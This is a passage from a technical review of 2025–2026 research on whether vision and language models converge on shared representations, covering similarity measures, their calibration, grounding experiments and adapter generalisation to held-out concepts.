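With only 1,024 items, each item has few close neighbours. If the set contains only one other car, two models may agree that it is the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car because nothing else is similar. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test but searched for neighbours among up to 15 million image-caption pairs. The score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62 when the sets grew in the same way, so size alone does not explain the drop.

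A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times chance, which is about 0.0000007 for 15 million items. (Koepke and colleagues put the ratio at about 800, which would be right for a million items.) They reasonably reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail. In a large set, a vision model may sensibly match a photo of a car to one taken from the same angle, while a language model just as sensibly matches the photo's caption to one about the same make of car.

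The score hardly changed when Koepke and colleagues let the neighbourhood grow with the set, so that it always contained the nearest 1% of items. Vision and language models therefore seem to agree roughly on which things belong together, but to disagree on which are most similar within a group. Neighbourhood size also affects the link with capability. Among a million items, more capable language models matched vision models more closely when the neighbourhood was 1% of the set, but no longer did when it was ten items.

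Newer language models mostly did not continue the trend, even under the original conditions. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, a line fitted to the models in the 2024 study predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than using their average as the guess for every model. On two measures closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued.

To test whether poor captions explained the weak alignment between vision and language models, Koepke and colleagues had Gemini describe ImageNet photographs in up to 500 words. Alignment rose until the captions reached 100 to 250 words and then levelled off. The researchers also measured the distance between every pair of items in each model and computed the rank correlation between two models' distances. Even with long captions, this correlation for a vision model and a language model reached only 51% to 58% of its value for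 two vision models.

Their conclusion that the two kinds of model share only coarse structure is less secure than this figure suggests. When they compared only distances between pictures of the same class, the agreement between language and vision models was 77% to 85% of that between vision models. For distances between class averages, it was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. So relative to the agreement between vision models, language models matched vision models about as well within classes as between them. The comparison is rough because ImageNet classes are narrow and the reference values differ, but it suggests that some fine structure is shared.

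### Scores that rise without any real similarity

Neighbour overlap has a chance level that is easy to calculate, but other popular measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), do not. To compute CKA, researchers subtract the average vector from each model's representations, make a table per model of the dot products of every pair of items, and take the cosine similarity of the two tables. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the raw score is too high for two reasons. First, vectors with many numbers, compared on few items, give a positive score even if they are random. Second, researchers usually report the highest score among all pairs of layers, and an encoder with 24 layers and a language model with 32 have 768 pairs. Larger models have longer vectors and more layers, so their scores would rise with size even if their representations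 had nothing in common.

The remedy is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer match their images, then repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of the best layers. Gröger and colleagues set the zero point at the level that only 5% of the scores from shuffled captions exceed. If the raw score is 0.60 and that level is 0.45, the calibrated score is (0.60 − 0.45)/(1 − 0.45), or 0.27. This has the same form as the correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests.

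Calibration lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between ability and neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on a common overall geometry. They name this weaker claim after Aristotle, Plato's student.

Their finding that local agreement survives is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' finding that agreement between close neighbours disappears in larger sets, because ten neighbours among 1,024 items are the nearest 1%, which is not very local. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that distinguishing relations from distances works better than distinguishing local from global structure. They devised a global counterpart to neighbour overlap and found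 that, after calibration, relations between items converged at both scales. When they also required the distances to match, agreement weakened considerably and the trend with capability flattened.

### When the captions describe the picture

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) answers part of this criticism. It compares every layer of several vision and language models. On the Wikipedia pairs, the highest score between a vision model and a language model was 0.143, between layer 21 of DINOv3 and layer 30 of Qwen3-8B. Two vision models compared with each other reached 0.538, and two language models reached about 0.5. The last layers never gave the best match, which makes sense if a language model's final layers specialize in choosing the next word. Most of the agreement lay in about 100 dimensions, although the language models' vectors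 have between 1,536 and 5,120.

They then tested whether Wikipedia captions, which are short and often describe little of what the picture shows, had hidden the relationship between a language model's capability and its alignment with vision models. For 21 language models, from the older BLOOMZ to recent Qwen and DeepSeek models, they correlated scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with alignment to the vision model DINOv3. The correlation was 0.46 on the Wikipedia pairs and 0.66 on DOCCI, a set of photographs that people had described in detail. It was still 0.59 after they cut the DOCCI descriptions to a tenth of their length, so the higher correlation probably depends more on how well the text describes the picture than on how long it is.

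This is a partial reply. With 21 models, the difference between 0.46 and 0.66 could well be due to chance, and a correlation across old and new models does not rule out a plateau among the newest. Herbst and colleagues also used only 10 neighbours among 1,024 items, so their results do not bear on the collapse in larger sets.

Alignment correlated with scores on school science questions (0.73) but not significantly with scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. By contrast, Huh and colleagues had reported that models more aligned with vision also did better on GSM8K. Herbst and colleagues suggest that knowledge about the world is common to pictures and text, while arithmetic reasoning is less so. If that is right, representational alignment indicates something about what a language model knows but little about how well it reasons.

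*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what models are converging to. Similarity scores between vision and language models are well above chance but well below those between two models of the same kind, and much of the dispute is over whether that counts as convergence.

### A high score and a usable connection

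Herbst and colleagues also scored models trained to connect images with text. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with short captions, and on DOCCI, separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3. Their scores were higher than those of CLIP and its successor SigLIP 2, but lower than those of the newer Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B.

DINOv3 and Qwen were trained separately, yet they score higher on representational alignment than CLIP's two encoders, which were trained to match pictures with captions. This is possible because the score depends only on whether pictures have the same neighbours as their captions, not on whether each picture lies close to its own caption. CLIP can use cosine similarity to pick out the caption "a dog" for a photograph of a dog, whereas DINOv3 and Qwen cannot be used this way until someone trains a map from one space to the other.

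Similarity measures are also poor at detecting the details that vision-language models tend to confuse. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (Yoon, Yue and Kim, 2025) paired images with true captions, unrelated captions, and captions with one wrong detail, such as "a brown dog chasing a blue ball" when the ball is red. Four similarity measures, including CKA, gave the true captions higher scores than the unrelated ones, but gave the subtly wrong captions almost the same scores as the true ones.

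That result was almost inevitable, because changing one word hardly moves a caption's vector, so a set of subtly wrong captions has much the same overall geometry as the set of true ones. This does not mean the models lack the detail, and Yoon and colleagues attribute the problem to the measures. Wherever the fault lies, a similarity score is little help in finding out whether a model can tell which shape is red.

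He, Trott and Khosla (2025) make the best case for a richer kind of agreement in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*. They trained a linear map to predict one model's vectors from the other's and scored it by the correlation between predicted and actual values on held-out items. Turning the photographs grey made no notable difference. Removing the background lowered the scores, and removing the objects lowered them further. When people preferred one of two images generated from the same prompt, the models also matched that image more closely to the prompt. They conclude that vision and language models share a code for meaning that is fine-grained enough to reflect human judgement.

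Their results with altered captions suggest a more modest similarity, mostly in which things are present. Reducing the captions to nouns or to nouns and verbs, or scrambling their word order, did not make them worse at predicting the vision model's vectors. How the things relate, such as whether a dog is chasing a man or a man is chasing a dog, therefore seems to add little. The alterations did make the captions harder to predict from the images, and scrambling had the largest effect. But scrambled captions lost more than bare nouns did, even though they contain all the nouns, so part of the loss may only reflect how strangely language models process scrambled text.

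Similar caution applies to comparisons among language models. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models. The paper attributes much of the similarity to the models' shared architecture, and argues that models converge in how they represent their inputs but not in how they reason about them.

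### When a linear map can exist

Gideoni and colleagues hold that misalignment causes many of the failures of vision-language models. They prove that, for two sets of representations of the same concepts, a linear map taking every concept's vector in the first set to its vector in the second exists if and only if every exact linear relation among the first set's vectors also holds among the corresponding vectors in the second.

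Suppose a vision encoder represents "horse" as (1, 0), "stripes" as (0, 1) and "zebra" as their sum, (1, 1). Any linear map must then send "zebra" to the sum of the vectors it assigns to "horse" and "stripes". If the language model represents "horse" as (2, 0, 0), "stripes" as (0, 1, 0) and "zebra" as (2, 1, 1), where the third coordinate encodes living in Africa, a linear map that gets "horse" and "stripes" right will send "zebra" to (2, 1, 0) instead of (2, 1, 1).

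A stronger condition is that the two sets have the same dot products between all pairs of concepts. A linear map that also preserves every distance exists if and only if this condition holds. To test it, Gideoni and colleagues took pairs of COCO photographs, computed the cosine similarity of the two images and of their two captions, and calculated the root-mean-square difference between these similarities. For two text models, this difference was 0.05, and they express the other differences as multiples of it.

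| Models compared | Difference in similarities |
|---|---|
| Two text models from one family | 1.0 |
| Two DINOv3 vision models | 1.3 |
| DINOv3 and a text model | 3.3 |
| CLIP's image encoder and CLIP's text encoder | 2.9 |
| DINOv3 and CLIP's image encoder | 10.9 |
| The text model and CLIP's text encoder | 11.2 |

They emphasize that the gap between vision and text is about three times the gap within either. But the first two rows compare models from the same family. When they compared DINOv3 with CLIP, a different kind of vision encoder, the gap was more than three times as large as the one between DINOv3 and text. This is probably because CLIP's similarities cover a different range of values from DINOv3's, and the measure counts that difference in full even if both models rank the pictures alike. Koepke and colleagues, who counted neighbours instead, found that DINOv2 and CLIP's image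 encoder agreed far better than vision and language models did. So the factor of three depends on the choice of models, and the measure mixes differences of scale with differences of structure.

Gideoni and colleagues then looked for analogies, such as king is to queen as man is to woman. In a language model's vectors, subtracting "king" from "queen" and adding "man" tends to give a vector near "woman". They built a dataset, VisLingA, by collecting photographs for 746 concepts from a well-known set of word analogies. They averaged the image vectors for each concept and checked whether the right answer was among the ten concepts nearest to the resulting vector. It was for more than 75% of the 15,455 analogies in every text model, and for less than 45% in every vision model.

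Some of this gap comes from the choice of concepts. The analogies were designed for words, and include "smartest", "unreasonable" and the names of many countries. In the sample the paper prints, all five pictures of Oman are credited to the Chief of the National Guard Bureau. An average of such pictures represents the country poorly, so a vision model's failure to place Oman's currency near it is hardly a flaw in the model.

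### From "no exact map" to "misaligned at any scale"

Gideoni and colleagues draw three conclusions from these results, each open to objection: no linear map preserves the concepts, the cause is a difference in the information that images and text contain, and misalignment should therefore persist however large the models become.

Under the theorem, an exact linear map can exist only if the relations in the starting set also hold in the target set, though the target set may have additional relations. VisLingA shows that language models have analogies that vision models lack, which rules out an exact linear map from language to vision. An adapter, however, maps from vision to language. Ruling out a map in that direction would require finding relations that hold among the images but not among the words, and a dataset built from word analogies is not designed to find them. In the zebra example,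 a map from vision to language does exist, since it only has to halve the first number, keep the second and drop the third.

Testing for an exact linear map is also uninformative. A set of 746 vectors of 1,024 numbers each is normally linearly independent, so an exact linear map to any set of word vectors would exist, but it would amount to a lookup table. When there are more concepts than dimensions, a tiny error is enough to rule out an exact map, even between two copies of one language model trained from different random starting points. A more useful test for a vision-language model is how well an approximate map works on concepts it was not trained on. Gideoni and colleagues tested this separately by training models with some concepts left out and by training 37 models with different encoders.

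Their argument about information is sound but limited. A model can't learn a shade of green from captions that never mention it, and Huh and colleagues had already conceded that this puts a ceiling on alignment. But their example, that the caption "green" doesn't convey the hue, is again about going from language to vision. A map from pictures to words may discard the hue. Knowing that there is a ceiling also doesn't tell us how far below it current models are. The best evidence that a gap will remain comes from Koepke and colleagues, who found that longer captions stopped helping while vision and language models still agreed with each other much less than models of the same kind do.

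Gideoni and colleagues accept that weaker forms of the hypothesis probably hold, and report that vision models improve slightly on the analogies as they get larger. They refute exact equivalence between models trained on images and models trained on text. Huh and colleagues had offered a proof of exact equivalence only for a world in which every event has one picture and one sentence.

### A theorem about when models agree

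If misalignment comes from the data, changing how models learn from the data might remove some of it. Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* that it would under certain conditions. A JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) learns to give similar vectors to two "views" of the same thing, while an extra training term stops it from giving every input the same vector.

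Their theorem concerns encoders trained separately, for example one on images and one on text. It assumes that each state of the world has its own picture and its own sentence, and that any two states are paired as often in the image views as in the text views. The two encoders are then solving the same problem when it is written in terms of those states. If that problem has only one solution up to rotation, both encoders will reach it, and a single rotation will turn one encoder's vectors into the other's.

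The idealized conditions include unlimited data, perfect training and a finite world. Balestriero and LeCun's upper limit on misalignment rises with the difference between the two encoders' pairings. This explains why common training methods align the encoders only partly. An image encoder that learns from two crops of one photograph can match them by their lighting and camera angle, which no caption mentions. A language model learns to continue a document, so its pairs share an author's wording and style, which no picture contains. By contrast, two different captions of the same scene share little besides its content.

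Researchers trained a text encoder with 109 million parameters on the texts attached to 940 million web images, treating texts about the same image as views of each other. On the original Wikipedia test, its overlap with the vision model DINOv2 was 0.184, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model over 600 times larger. An encoder trained by matching texts reached about the same score with 21.6 million samples as a model trained on the same texts to predict the next word did with 900 million.

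The pictures and the test stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the difference between pictures and words does not by itself cause misalignment. The text encoder still had some help from vision, although it never received an image. The images determined which texts it had to treat as alike, and a vision-language model, LLaVA, wrote two of the three texts for each image. Even at 0.184, fewer than two in ten neighbours are shared.

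Balestriero and LeCun also tested how well a single rotation could connect image and text representations. They fitted it on about 1,000 image-caption pairs from Flickr and used it to find the right caption for each of 1,000 new photographs. The version of their encoder trained on Flickr captions ranked the right caption first for 24.6% of photographs, and CLIP's text encoder did so for 32.0%. Here too, the encoder with the higher similarity score did worse at the task, as CLIP's neighbours agreed less with DINOv2's (0.167, against at least 0.204). The encoder trained on the texts of 940 million images did better than both, with 34.9%.

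### Agreement up to a rotation

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, asked whether vision and language models also agree in how their internal states affect their answers, which neighbour counts and distances do not measure. For each word, they computed the direction in which a small change to a model's internal vectors most increases its tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation that maps one model's directions onto another's for some words, then applied it to words not used in the fitting.

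In one experiment, researchers took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to the visual tokens of a dog photograph inside Qwen3-VL-2B. Qwen3-VL-2B then reported an elephant. When they added the direction to one half of a picture of two dogs side by side, the answer changed for that half alone in 92% of tests, across four language models and 24 pairs of objects. Without the added direction, the answer almost never changed this way.

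This is evidence about what information the model uses, which similarity scores cannot provide. But Qwen3-VL learned from images and text together, and Murphy and Brostow found its visual directions by working backwards from the words in its answers. A cleaner test used 19 image classifiers trained only to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Rotated directions from language models raised the score of the right class, and the reverse also worked, for all 437 pairs of models. The effects were 20% to 23% as strong as those of the receiving model's own directions. About two thirds of the effect was shared by related classes, so a push towards one breed of dog mostly raised the scores of dogs in general.

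Murphy and Brostow describe the models as agreeing "approximately up to a rotation", because a rotation did 81% to 92% as well as the best linear map in most of their comparisons. These percentages are relative to the best linear map, which for the classifiers was itself only about a quarter as strong as the model's own directions.

The agreement also disappeared for DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images without labels. With a classifier attached, they matched the language models' directions less well than a version with randomized layers did, and larger versions did worse. The other classifiers learned to sort images into 1,000 named classes chosen by people, so they learned distinctions that language already makes. DINOv2, the encoder behind much of the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, has neighbourhoods that partly match those of language models, but by this test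 it has no directions that work like words, so an adapter and further training would have to supply them.

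## Whether training on images changes how a model handles words

Training a language model to work with a vision encoder usually changes the language model's weights. If images ground words, the effects of this change should be detectable even when the input contains no image. For example, a model trained on photographs of wilted plants should answer some written questions about wilting better than one trained only on text.

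To test whether training on images changes how a model handles words, researchers give the same written questions to a vision-language model and the language model its developers started from, such as LLaVA-1.5 and Vicuna. Any difference between the two must come from the later training. Comparing unrelated models would not isolate that effect, because they also differ in size, training text and much else.

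Training on images usually adds new text as well, such as captions. *What do Models Learn From Training on More Than Text?* (Hagström, 2022) found no significant difference in visual commonsense knowledge between multimodal models and text-only models trained on text about visual things. The ideal comparison therefore includes a third, otherwise identical model trained on the captions without the pictures. *Is BERT Blind?* (2023), an early positive result, reported that exposure to images helped on written tasks that need visual reasoning but not on other language tasks. However, it compared models such as CLIP and BERT, which differ in more than their exposure to images.

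### Nails, eagles and implied pictures

According to the theory of embodied simulation, people understand language partly by re-creating the experience it describes. Reading "She tossed the ball" would activate some of the brain tissue involved in throwing a ball or watching someone throw one. Much of the evidence comes from a picture-matching task. People read "He hammered the nail into the wall", see a picture of a nail, and say whether the sentence mentioned the object. The answer is yes whichever way the nail points, but people respond faster when it is horizontal, as a nail in a wall would be. The sentence doesn't state the nail's direction, so readers must have inferred it.

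Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024), in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, adapted this task for models. They mainly tested ImageBind, which turns sentences, pictures and sounds into vectors in one shared space. Each item had two sentences and two pictures or sounds, and they checked whether each sentence's vector was closer to that of its matching picture or sound than to that of the other. To find where failures arose, they replaced the pictures, and separately the sentences, with explicit statements such as "the nail is horizontal".

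| Implied feature | Example | Sentence matched to picture or sound | Sentence matched to explicit statement | Picture or sound matched to explicit statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | An eagle in the sky or in its nest | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colour | Coffee with or without milk | Yes | No | Yes |
| Orientation | A nail in a wall or in a floor | No | No | Yes |
| Size | A bottle in your fridge or at the end of a counter | No | No | No |
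| Volume | A baby crying next to you or down the hall | No | No | No |

ImageBind could tell a horizontal nail from a vertical one in a picture, but its vector for the sentence did not reflect the nail's direction, so the problem with orientation was on the language side. The odd colour result may be due to there being only 12 items. Even in the successful cases, many of the differences in similarity were only about 0.01.

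GPT-2 and BERT, which learned from text alone, showed no sensitivity to any feature when matching sentences to explicit statements. Jones and colleagues consider this consistent with the idea that learning from images helps. The evidence is weak because the difference between GPT-2 and ImageBind was not itself significant, and the two models differ in more than whether they were trained on images. An average of GPT-2's last-layer vectors may also fail to capture an inference that the model could make if asked.

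The models also matched people only partly. People responded 47 milliseconds more slowly on average when the picture was mismatched. ImageBind's similarities predicted some of the variation in response times for shape, but the effect of a mismatch remained after the researchers accounted for them. ViLT, which processes words and image patches in a single network, predicted human response times for shape better than CLIP did, although it trained on 4 million image-caption pairs and CLIP trained on 400 million. BridgeTower, which also combines its processing of words and images, did worse than CLIP, so it is unclear whether tighter integration makes a model more humanlike.

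It is also unclear what the human effect shows. Readers might first work out in words that the nail is horizontal, then picture it as a by-product. A model that reproduces the effect could then be either a sign that simulation is unnecessary or a working example of how simulation happens.

### Written questions about the senses

*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares closely matched models trained with and without images. One of its tests has 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining an experience. For example, if someone cuts the number 3 in half horizontally, which way does the opening of the bottom part face? The correct answer is left, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "up". Other questions concern sounds, textures, tastes and smells.

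| Text-only model and its image-trained sibling | Visual questions | Other senses |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B → LLaVA-1.6 | 32.6% → 35.3% | 52.4% → 57.6% |
| Mistral-7B → LLaVA-1.6 | 31.4% → 35.9% | 71.9% → 70.0% |
| Qwen2-7B → Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.9% → 41.7% | 73.1% → 74.3% |
| Qwen2-72B → Qwen2-VL-72B | 52.8% → 54.5% | 86.3% → 87.5% |
| People | 85.2% | 88.0% |

The average gain over all questions was 2.32 points, and Yang and colleagues conclude that image training gives no clear advantage. That is a little too negative, since all four pairs improved on the visual questions, by 2.7 points on average, against 1.4 on the others. The result also depends on which language model is used for comparison. Yang and colleagues compared the smaller Qwen2-VL with the base version of Qwen2-7B. Compared with the instruction-tuned version, it scores 5.9 points higher on visual questions and 3.6 lower on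 the rest. All these gains are small next to the gap of at least 30 points between these models and people on visual questions.

Their other test checks whether a model's vector for a word such as "small" lies closer to "little" than to "big". BERT scored highest, at 72.2%, while its image-trained counterpart VisualBERT scored 64.2%. This test is less informative about the senses because opposites occur in the same sentences and common words tend to have similar vectors. A model can therefore place "dry" closer to "wet" than to "waterless" even if it has learned what "dry" means.

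### Gains that do not come from seeing

Some image-trained models clearly beat their text-only counterparts on text, but the reasons have little to do with the meanings of words. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) turned annotated scenes into written descriptions and asked yes/no questions that required knowing facts such as that a dog is a mammal. The image-trained model did better in six of seven pairs. On direct questions, such as whether a cat is an animal, the two models in most pairs did about equally well. Paired models also organized their concepts almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.95.

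Qin and colleagues conclude that image training helped the models apply knowledge they already had. The improvement may come from practice, since image training includes many questions about scenes. Most of the image-trained models scored near chance without the descriptions, so they had not memorized the answers, but they could still have become better at answering such questions.

Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, found that a model trained on images did better than a text-only one on a task with no visual content. Their tests included long lists of statements such as "James lives in Tokyo", from which a model had to retrieve one fact. On one retrieval task, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0% and its text-only counterpart 62.6%.

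To find the cause, they trained a small model from scratch on written lists of up to eight coloured shapes. Its accuracy on longer lists was 37.2%. They then replaced the written lists with pictures of the shapes, and later mixed text back in. Accuracy on long written lists rose to 69.5%. By swapping internal states between runs, they found that the text-only model had been locating items by their position in the list, which fails when the list gets longer. The red circle can be anywhere in a picture, so the model had to match items by content, and it kept doing so when it went back to text. Inserting meaningless tokens into the written lists, without any pictures, also raised accuracy, to 57.5%. Image training can therefore raise a model's score on text by giving it a better search method, without changing what "red" means to the model.

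### Counting shapes that exist only as code

A fairer test of grounding would use a written task that gets much easier if the model can picture the scene. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, built one from short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums line by line. The model reads a program and must count how many of each shape the program would draw. One simple program draws a line from (4.5, 0) to (54.5, 0) and another from (59, 55) to (0, 55). These lines are parallel but 50 and 59 units long, so their shape is a trapezium. The code is hard to follow when it draws up to eight randomly rotated shapes with their lines in shuffled order, but the shapes are still easy to count in the drawing.

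Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral did far better with the drawing than with the code. On the code, they did no better than their text-only counterparts, whether or not the prompt included worked examples and allowed step-by-step reasoning. LLaVA was right 6% of the time from the drawing and 7% from the code, while its text-only counterpart was right 9% of the time from the code. Because LLaVA could not do the task even with the drawing, the comparison with its counterpart is uninformative, and the researchers left it out of the rest of the study.

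Singh and colleagues also tested whether image training had changed how the models represent the code. Probes for the number of rectangles or trapeziums did about as well on both siblings. The researchers then trained linear maps to match a model's vector for a program with DINOv2's vector for the drawing, and tested whether the maps could pick the right match from 256 candidates. Image training gave no advantage on this task, or on the same task with captions of ordinary photographs. Both siblings beat a model with random weights, so text training alone had produced some of the relevant structure.

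One study calls a model weakly multimodal if it can answer questions about images, and strongly multimodal if image training also improves how it represents text. By these definitions, the models in the study were only weakly multimodal.

Their remedy is self-distillation, which trains a model to reproduce its own internal states. They made two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The teacher stayed fixed and received the drawing, while the student received only the code. Neither copy received the question or the correct counts. In every layer, training moved the student's vector at the start of the answer towards the teacher's. The error is the average squared difference between the two vectors after scaling each to length 1. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which gives an error of 0.04.

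After training on programs with at most four shapes, the student usually beat both the original model and its text-only sibling, even on programs with up to eight. The gains were modest when the prompt included worked examples, and the student's score on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, fell from 72.5% to 70.1%. The improvement may not mean that the student pictures the shapes, because it had practised on thousands of these programs and the other two models had not. Training another copy on the same code, without the teacher's states, would show how much of the improvement came from the drawings.

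### A visual direction in written reasoning

More recent evidence suggests that models do use something related to images when they reason about space in words. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) subtracted a model's average vector for images from its average vector for text to get a direction that separates the two. They then removed that direction from the model's internal states while it answered written questions. For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the state (3, 4) leaves (0, 4).

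Removing this direction from Chameleon-7B, which learned images and text together, cut accuracy on written navigation problems by 27.6 points and raised accuracy on true/false logic by 5.6 points. Removing random directions did not have the same effect, so the model relies on this direction for spatial problems in particular.

It is less certain whether image training created this direction. The same direction hardly mattered in the text-only LLaMA-7B, and Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that multimodal training introduced it. But LLaMA-7B is not an earlier version of Chameleon, and a direction from one network may not mean anything in another. The Qwen models are more closely related. Removing Qwen2.5-VL's direction from the text-only Qwen2.5-7B hurt spatial tasks 18.5 points more than logic tasks, so part of the structure must have existed before any image training. This is compatible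 with the shape-counting result, because a model can depend on a direction even if image training did not improve its performance on the task. The researchers also say they have not shown that models construct an image-like scene.

### Training the word representations directly

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Helps Reasoning in Language Models*, seem to contradict the shape-counting study, since they report that vision improves language models on written tests. Their language models never receive images. During ordinary text training, they add a second objective, which rewards the model for arranging a batch of captions in the way that a frozen vision model arranges the matching pictures:

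total error = error in predicting the next word + λ × (1 − similarity)

Here λ is a small weight and the similarity is a measure such as CKA. With this objective, a small GPT-2 trained from scratch gained 4.33 points on COPA, a test of cause and effect, and 1.2 points on average across several tests. Fine-tuning larger models with it raised scores on GSM8K's mathematical word problems by up to 2.65 points, but many gains were below one point. Gan and colleagues tried three versions of the objective and highlighted the best for each test, which makes the method look better. For example, the three versions changed Llama-3-8B's score on MathQA by −0.43, −0.16 and +0.11 points.

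Two controls suggest that the pictures contribute something. A vision model with random weights worked less well, and so did standard methods for constraining a model's weights or representations. It is hard to say what the pictures contribute, because performance on arithmetic word problems improved as much as on any other task, though these problems seem to need little visual knowledge. Gan and colleagues do not claim to have produced systematic visual reasoning.

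The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Singh and colleagues found that the usual training, on questions about images, did not change how models handle text. Gan and colleagues tested a different kind of training, with an objective that acts directly on the representations of text. This is much closer to the self-distillation that Singh and colleagues propose as a remedy. The tasks also differ. A model could gain a point or two on general reasoning and still fail completely to count shapes from coordinates, and such a small gain would be hard to see in the shape-counting results anyway.

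### What a tie between siblings counts against

When an image-trained model does no better on text than its text-only counterpart, the result counts against the claim that current training grounds words, but not against grounding through images in principle. The usual training rewards a model for using visual tokens when they are present, and a model can learn to do that while processing the word "plant" exactly as before. If the gains from self-distillation hold up against a better control, they would mean that the information was available to transfer but ordinary training did not reward transferring it. A tie would not be surprising on Harnad's account either, since these models learn words first and are trained on images later.

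A tie may also mean that text had already taught the models what the images could, as Søgaard and others would expect. The level of the scores helps separate these explanations. If both siblings do about as well as people, text was probably enough, but if both do far worse, as on the questions about cut-up digits, text was not enough and the images did not make up for it.

People born blind offer a rough human parallel, though they also have touch and hearing, which the models lack. Yang and colleagues point to research in which blind people learned a good deal about the shape, texture and size of things through language, but had much more trouble than sighted people in sorting animals by colour. This suggests testing siblings on facts that people rarely write down. Siblings should tie on whether houseplants wilt without water, since almost any text about houseplants mentions it, but they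 might differ on how a drooping plant looks from behind, which few texts describe.

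## Training experiments on alignment and integration

Training experiments can test why a vision-language model fails because they change the suspected cause, which a low similarity score or a tie between an image-trained model and its text-only counterpart cannot do. *Large Vision-Language Model Alignment and Misalignment* (2025), a survey, makes the strongest version of the claim these experiments test, that misalignment between visual and textual representations limits a model's performance however good its encoder and language model are separately. If so, a model deprived of alignment should fail where neither part fails alone, and a model given more alignment should improve. Some researchers have tried reducing or increasing alignment, while others have changed only what the training objective rewards.

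### Leaving out the zebras

Gideoni and colleagues left a few concepts at a time out of the training of the adapter, which maps images into the language model's representation space. The idea came from machine translation. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues fitted a linear map between English and Spanish word vectors, and it also translated words they had not used to fit it, because the two languages' word vectors are arranged similarly. If images and words share enough structure, an adapter trained on photographs of everything except zebras should still map a zebra to roughly the right place among the language model's word representations. Without shared structure, the adapter would learn only individual pairings of images and words, and could not place a concept left out of its training.

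Gideoni and colleagues tested this with small and large models. For the small models, they connected a frozen image classifier to a small GPT-2 and trained only the connection, using captioned photographs. One version wrote captions, and the other chose the text that best matched a picture from 1,000 short texts. The large model was LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters. Its usual image encoder, CLIP, has learned from captions, so they replaced it with one that had only learned to classify photographs. In the second stage of training, they kept the language model's original weights fixed and trained small additions to them.

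Gideoni and colleagues removed zebras, bananas, pizzas, umbrellas and toothbrushes from the small models' training data. They tested the large model on ten more concepts, including volcanoes and violins, using three training runs that each left out five. To remove a concept, they deleted every example whose text named it or whose image resembled it, at most 9% of the data. They then showed the models about 100 photographs of each concept and checked whether the models named it.

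| Model | Trained without the concepts | Trained on all the data |
|---|---|---|
| Small, choosing a text | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Small, writing a caption | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 21.5% | 87.3% |

The encoder had learned to recognize each of the missing concepts, and LLaVA's language model could still answer written questions about them after the training, such as which horse-like animal has black and white stripes. More complex adapters helped little. In the small captioning model, a linear adapter found 1.2% of the missing concepts, one with a non-linear step found 2.0%, and one using attention found 2.2%.

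LLaVA described one zebra as "a black and white striped giraffe" and one pizza as a large round pie with a crust. The stripes and the crust had reached the language model, so the adapter passed on much of the visual information from the encoder. But this task is close to Harnad's zebra test, and LLaVA mostly failed it, even though it had the stripes and an animal and its language model had learned the word for that combination.

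A few examples also seem to be enough to repair the failure. Early on, the filter missed about 20 examples that spelled "tooth brush" as two words, and training on them made LLaVA detect toothbrushes much more often. A stricter filter roughly halved its success on the missing concepts, so some of the 21.5% may come from other examples the filter missed. Gideoni and colleagues also checked whether LLaVA was guessing from context, since a list of things in a bathroom will probably mention a toothbrush anyway. When they asked for only the main object, in at most eight tokens, its detection rate was still 19.6%.

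LLaVA normally trains on 1.2 million examples, so a gap that 20 pictures can narrow so much is hardly a deep barrier between vision and language. The gap still matters for the many things that few captioned pictures show. Even when Gideoni and colleagues removed nothing, the small models failed on most of the ten extra concepts, probably because those concepts rarely appeared in the training photographs. LLaVA names dog breeds poorly, apparently for the same reason.

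People may have a similar gap. Gideoni and colleagues compare their test to a question William Molyneux asked John Locke in the seventeenth century, whether someone born blind who gained sight would recognize by eye the shapes they knew by touch. Held and colleagues found in 2011 that newly sighted people could not do this at first but could within days.

This is good evidence that an adapter generalizes poorly to concepts missing from its paired training data, but weaker evidence about the failures that Gideoni and colleagues set out to explain. A model that miscounts a chicken's legs has been trained on many captions containing "three" and "leg", so missing concepts don't explain its error.

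### Whether caption-trained encoders escape

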